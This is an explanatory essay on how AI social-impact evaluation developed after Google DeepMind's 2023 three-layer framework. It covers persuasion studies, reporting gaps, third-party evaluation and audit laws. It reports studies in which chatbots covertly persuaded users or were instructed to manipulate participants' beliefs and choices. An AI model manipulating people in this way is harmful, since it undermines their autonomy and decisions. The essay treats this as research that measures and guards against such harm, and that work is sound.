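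Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This supports the claim that context determines whether a capability does harm. It also complicates the three-layer framework, because it shows that studying people doesn't guarantee realism. A 14-minute chat with paid volunteers counts as a human interaction evaluation without testing whether people would have such a conversation in ordinary life. Weidinger and colleagues stress that a narrow test may miss a harm, but it may also exaggerate one.

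The covert result is limited to one policy over eight weeks, and it doesn't separate how often the subject came up from how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. Open persuasion can also reach people in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and reportedly now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

Systemic evaluations would test whether AI persuasion has changed politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and finds no evidence of it working outside studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. The significance of that missing evidence depends on how thoroughly people have looked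 for it, and systemic evaluations were the rarest kind in the 2023 survey. A one-point shift could decide a close election and still be smaller than the margin of error in most opinion polls.

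## How was the framework received, and did evaluation practice change?

The October 2023 post drew little published reaction. McKay's *Google DeepMind Proposes Framework for Social and Ethical AI Risk Assessment*, an article on the AI news site Maginative, summarised the layers and the gaps approvingly and raised no objections. McKay also blurred the division of responsibility by writing that developers should examine their models while "the broader public" can assess how the models work in practice and affect society. Under the framework, assessing how models work in practice falls mainly to companies that build applications, which are often the developers themselves. McKay therefore gave these companies less responsibility than Google DeepMind's own researchers did.

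CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, applied the layers in an article on malicious code, radicalisation and attack planning. The article argues that evaluators need to study the attackers as well as the model, including how ready they are to adopt new technology and how their groups work. CREST changed the third layer, which in Google DeepMind's framework covers AI's effects on society, to cover social conditions that make an AI system more or less dangerous, such as demographic change or people's growing dependence on AI. Both are worth studying, but they require different measurements. CREST also gave the 2023 survey's figure for human interaction as the figure for systemic impact, and vice versa.

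Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) considered using the 2023 paper's list of harms in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a large study of developers' reports, but rejected it as "too narrowly scoped to only model behaviors". This criticism is odd, because the 2023 paper's main argument is that evaluating model behaviour is not enough, and its list of harms includes exploitative labour. Reuel and colleagues then limited their own study to things a developer can assess without knowing how anyone will use the model. They discussed the list in only a single clause and did not dispute the framework's three layers.

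Two later works by other researchers, each with its own approach, support the framework's claim that testing models alone leaves out something important, though neither shows that three layers are the right number. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, used ideas from engineering and risk theory to review 210 safety benchmarks and found sociotechnical shortcomings as well as technical ones. They recommend mapping what benchmarks can and cannot measure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "downstream impact assessment" as a research priority separate from tests of the system.

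### Did Google DeepMind follow its own proposal?

Six months after the post, the company published *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, an account of how it had evaluated its Gemini models. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) repeated the argument for looking beyond the model and said their account dealt primarily with the core models. Most of the detail concerns the capability layer.

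At that layer, the company ran two sets of tests. Model builders used "development evaluations" repeatedly to track progress and fix problems. Before the company decided whether to release a model, other staff ran "assurance evaluations" with prompts the builders had not seen. This was close to what the 2023 paper had asked for. The assurance testers still worked for the company, but outside organisations also tested Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that generation.

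The company had also started to fill the gap in tests of images. In one new kind of test, evaluators showed a model a photograph of a person and asked about something that could not be determined from the picture, such as the person's level of education. A model that answered anyway might be relying on a stereotype. An internal review panel had prompted further work of this kind after reviewing early multimodal models and finding the existing measures of bias inadequate.

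The human interaction layer received much less attention. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues wrote that the company was adding studies of people to its methods. They cited experiments by several leading AI laboratories as evidence that such studies are practical, but did not describe one on Gemini. People did take part in the Gemini tests, but as raters and red teamers whose job was to find out what the model would do. The company gave them specialised training, limits on their hours, the right to opt out and a living wage. Harm to these workers also falls under the human interaction layer.

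In its 2024 account, Google DeepMind cited outside research on systemic impact, including the Stack Overflow study. The company itself assessed the impact of models in development, launched products gradually, and monitored incidents and user feedback. The framework's division of responsibility gives the company some excuse at this layer, but not at the human interaction layer, since Google builds applications as well as models.

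Human interaction evaluation became more established through a different programme, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks from the company's most advanced models, first released in May 2024. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the level of ability at which someone could misuse a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, listed manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research.

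The tests behind this involve human participants. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) described nine studies with more than 10,000 participants, and thanked both Weidinger and Isaac. The researchers measured each participant's attitude to a topic, then randomly assigned them to an AI model told to manipulate, a model without that explicit instruction, or a comparison group without AI. They then measured the attitude again and gave participants a chance to act on it. Participants made simulated investments in the finance studies and chose between dietary supplements in the health studies.

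The models were least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. An average across domains would therefore be a poor guide to any one of them, which illustrates the 2023 framework's argument about context. King called the result a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world" but cautioned that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The before-and-after design can detect a change of mind during a study, but measuring harm that builds up over months of use would need something more like the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

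Google DeepMind was still testing for manipulation a year after the capability level appeared. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on manipulation that includes independent external testing. The capability assessment in that section runs to about eleven pages, compared with five for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for cybersecurity. Page counts are weak evidence of rigour, but these show that manipulation was a substantial part of the report.

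This is real but narrow progress on the second layer. Manipulation entered routine testing as a severe risk from deliberate misuse, which doesn't cover overreliance on an ordinary, helpful assistant. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines all its misuse categories by what a model could help someone do, rather than by changes in employment, public knowledge or the natural environment.

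Reporting on more familiar harms can be much sparser. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives results from some of the content safety tests run during the model's development and notes that these were automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red teaming. The results show whether scores went up or down, but not how people respond to the model's answers.

### What developers report

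The broadest evidence on the rest of the industry comes from Reuel and colleagues. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit developers.

They checked each report for seven kinds of social impact, taken from Solaiman and colleagues' categories for the model itself. A report scored 0 on a kind of impact if it didn't mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. The table gives the share of release reports that scored 0.

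| Dimension | Silent reports, out of 186 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data and content moderation labour | 171 | 91.9% |
| Privacy and data protection | 154 | 82.8% |
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | 125 | 67.2% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 | 65.1% |
| Environmental costs and emissions | 109 | 58.6% |
| Financial costs | 100 | 53.8% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 50.0% |

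These dimensions are subjects rather than layers, so the table can't be compared with the percentages in the 2023 survey. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out evaluations of effects on people and society, so a developer could score 3 on all seven dimensions without having studied any users. The figures show that reporting is patchy even for things developers can examine before release.

Reuel and colleagues scored only how much developers disclosed, so the scores don't show whether developers ran tests they didn't report or whether the reported tests were sound. Their sample includes small academic and non-profit projects as well as the largest companies. Google had the highest average of any developer, 1.30 out of 3, which falls between a vague mention and a concrete result.

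Reporting has also become less detailed in some areas. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the study, and Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The decline was steepest for environmental costs, where the average score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less clear, because its average for that last quarter, 1.09, was the highest since early 2023, although quarterly averages over so few models vary widely.

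The interviews suggest that some of this non-reporting is deliberate. One company employee said that the environment "has become a touchy subject" and that firms report nothing to avoid looking bad. Another said that their company plays down bias because of the political climate. For privacy and moderation labour, Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps more to a lack of reliable methods. Ten interviews can't establish how common any of these motives are, but the environmental figures fit the first employee's account well, because developers had shown a few years earlier that they could report environmental impacts.

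*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traces who carried out and who paid for every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The study sorts evaluations by evaluator and funder, so it doesn't show how many involved users or society.

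### Who ended up doing the work

The 2023 framework proposed that model developers be mainly responsible for evaluating capability, but in the records that Reuel and colleagues collected, third parties did much of that work. The dataset has 1,388 third-party results on sensitive content alone. Third-party evaluations scored an average of 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own evaluations.

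That comparison favors third-party evaluators because Reuel and colleagues found their papers by searching for evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, whereas they counted a developer's release report even if it didn't address the subject. Still, the number of third-party studies shows that outsiders can test a model's answers for bias or hate speech without waiting for its developer. Third parties mostly evaluate prominent American and Chinese models, and less popular ones may get little scrutiny from anyone.

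Outsiders can do far less where the evidence is inside the company. The dataset contains no third-party results on data and content moderation labour, which 92% of developers' release reports did not cover. Only a developer can say with authority how many people labelled its data, in which countries and on what terms. Energy use raises similar problems. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power won't even disclose a data centre's postcode, which makes it hard to work out the effects of the electricity it uses.

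Governments and civic groups are supposed to lead on evaluating systemic impact, but unless companies are required to disclose, they depend on companies' goodwill for much of the evidence. Reuel and colleagues recommend requiring developers to be transparent and suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, divides responsibility for evaluations differently from the 2023 framework. It describes four arrangements, in which an evaluation is developed by a government, a government working with contractors, a third party with a grant, or an AI company. It also gives nine criteria to help decide which candidates are capable of developing a given evaluation and which of those are suitable. This approach explicitly accounts for a company's conflict of interest, while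 the 2023 framework relies mainly on knowledge and access. For example, a developer that knows its model closely is a capable evaluator but may still be unsuitable because it has an interest in selling the model.

### The four conditions

The 2023 paper also set four conditions for evaluation to work. Evaluations must exist, organisations must run them regularly, the results must have consequences, and the practice must become standardised and independent.

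Progress has been clearest on the first condition. Google DeepMind has published all the materials needed to repeat its manipulation studies, so other developers can no longer say that no method exists. Coverage is still uneven, and one interviewee complained to Reuel and colleagues that designing new kinds of social impact evaluation takes an enormous amount of time.

Regular use is harder to establish, partly because developers don't always publish safety reports on time. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics said broke commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google may well have run the tests before the release, but people outside the company had no report they could use to check.

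Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations feed into release decisions, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a step for deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The critical capability levels are thresholds that the company chose itself, whereas the 2023 paper had declined to set any. The incentives to evaluate social impacts look weaker. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

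Standardisation has advanced furthest for benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a shared format for reporting results. By June 2026 its collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models, with English-language benchmarks over-represented. The format makes capability tests easier to compare but does not help with studies of users. Governments don't agree on methods either. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the UK's AI Security Institute but objected that its tests and those of its American counterpart lacked a common standard.

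Independent evaluation has grown, but it has mostly focused on the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws partly on its authors' own experience, describes current third-party work as "predominantly model-centric capability evaluation" by a small number of specialised organisations and government agencies. Only a few developers take part, and participation is voluntary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

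Some evaluation practices are becoming a legal matter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes third-party evaluation, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework describing how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could pass that audit without anyone having studied how its chatbot affects the people who use it every day.
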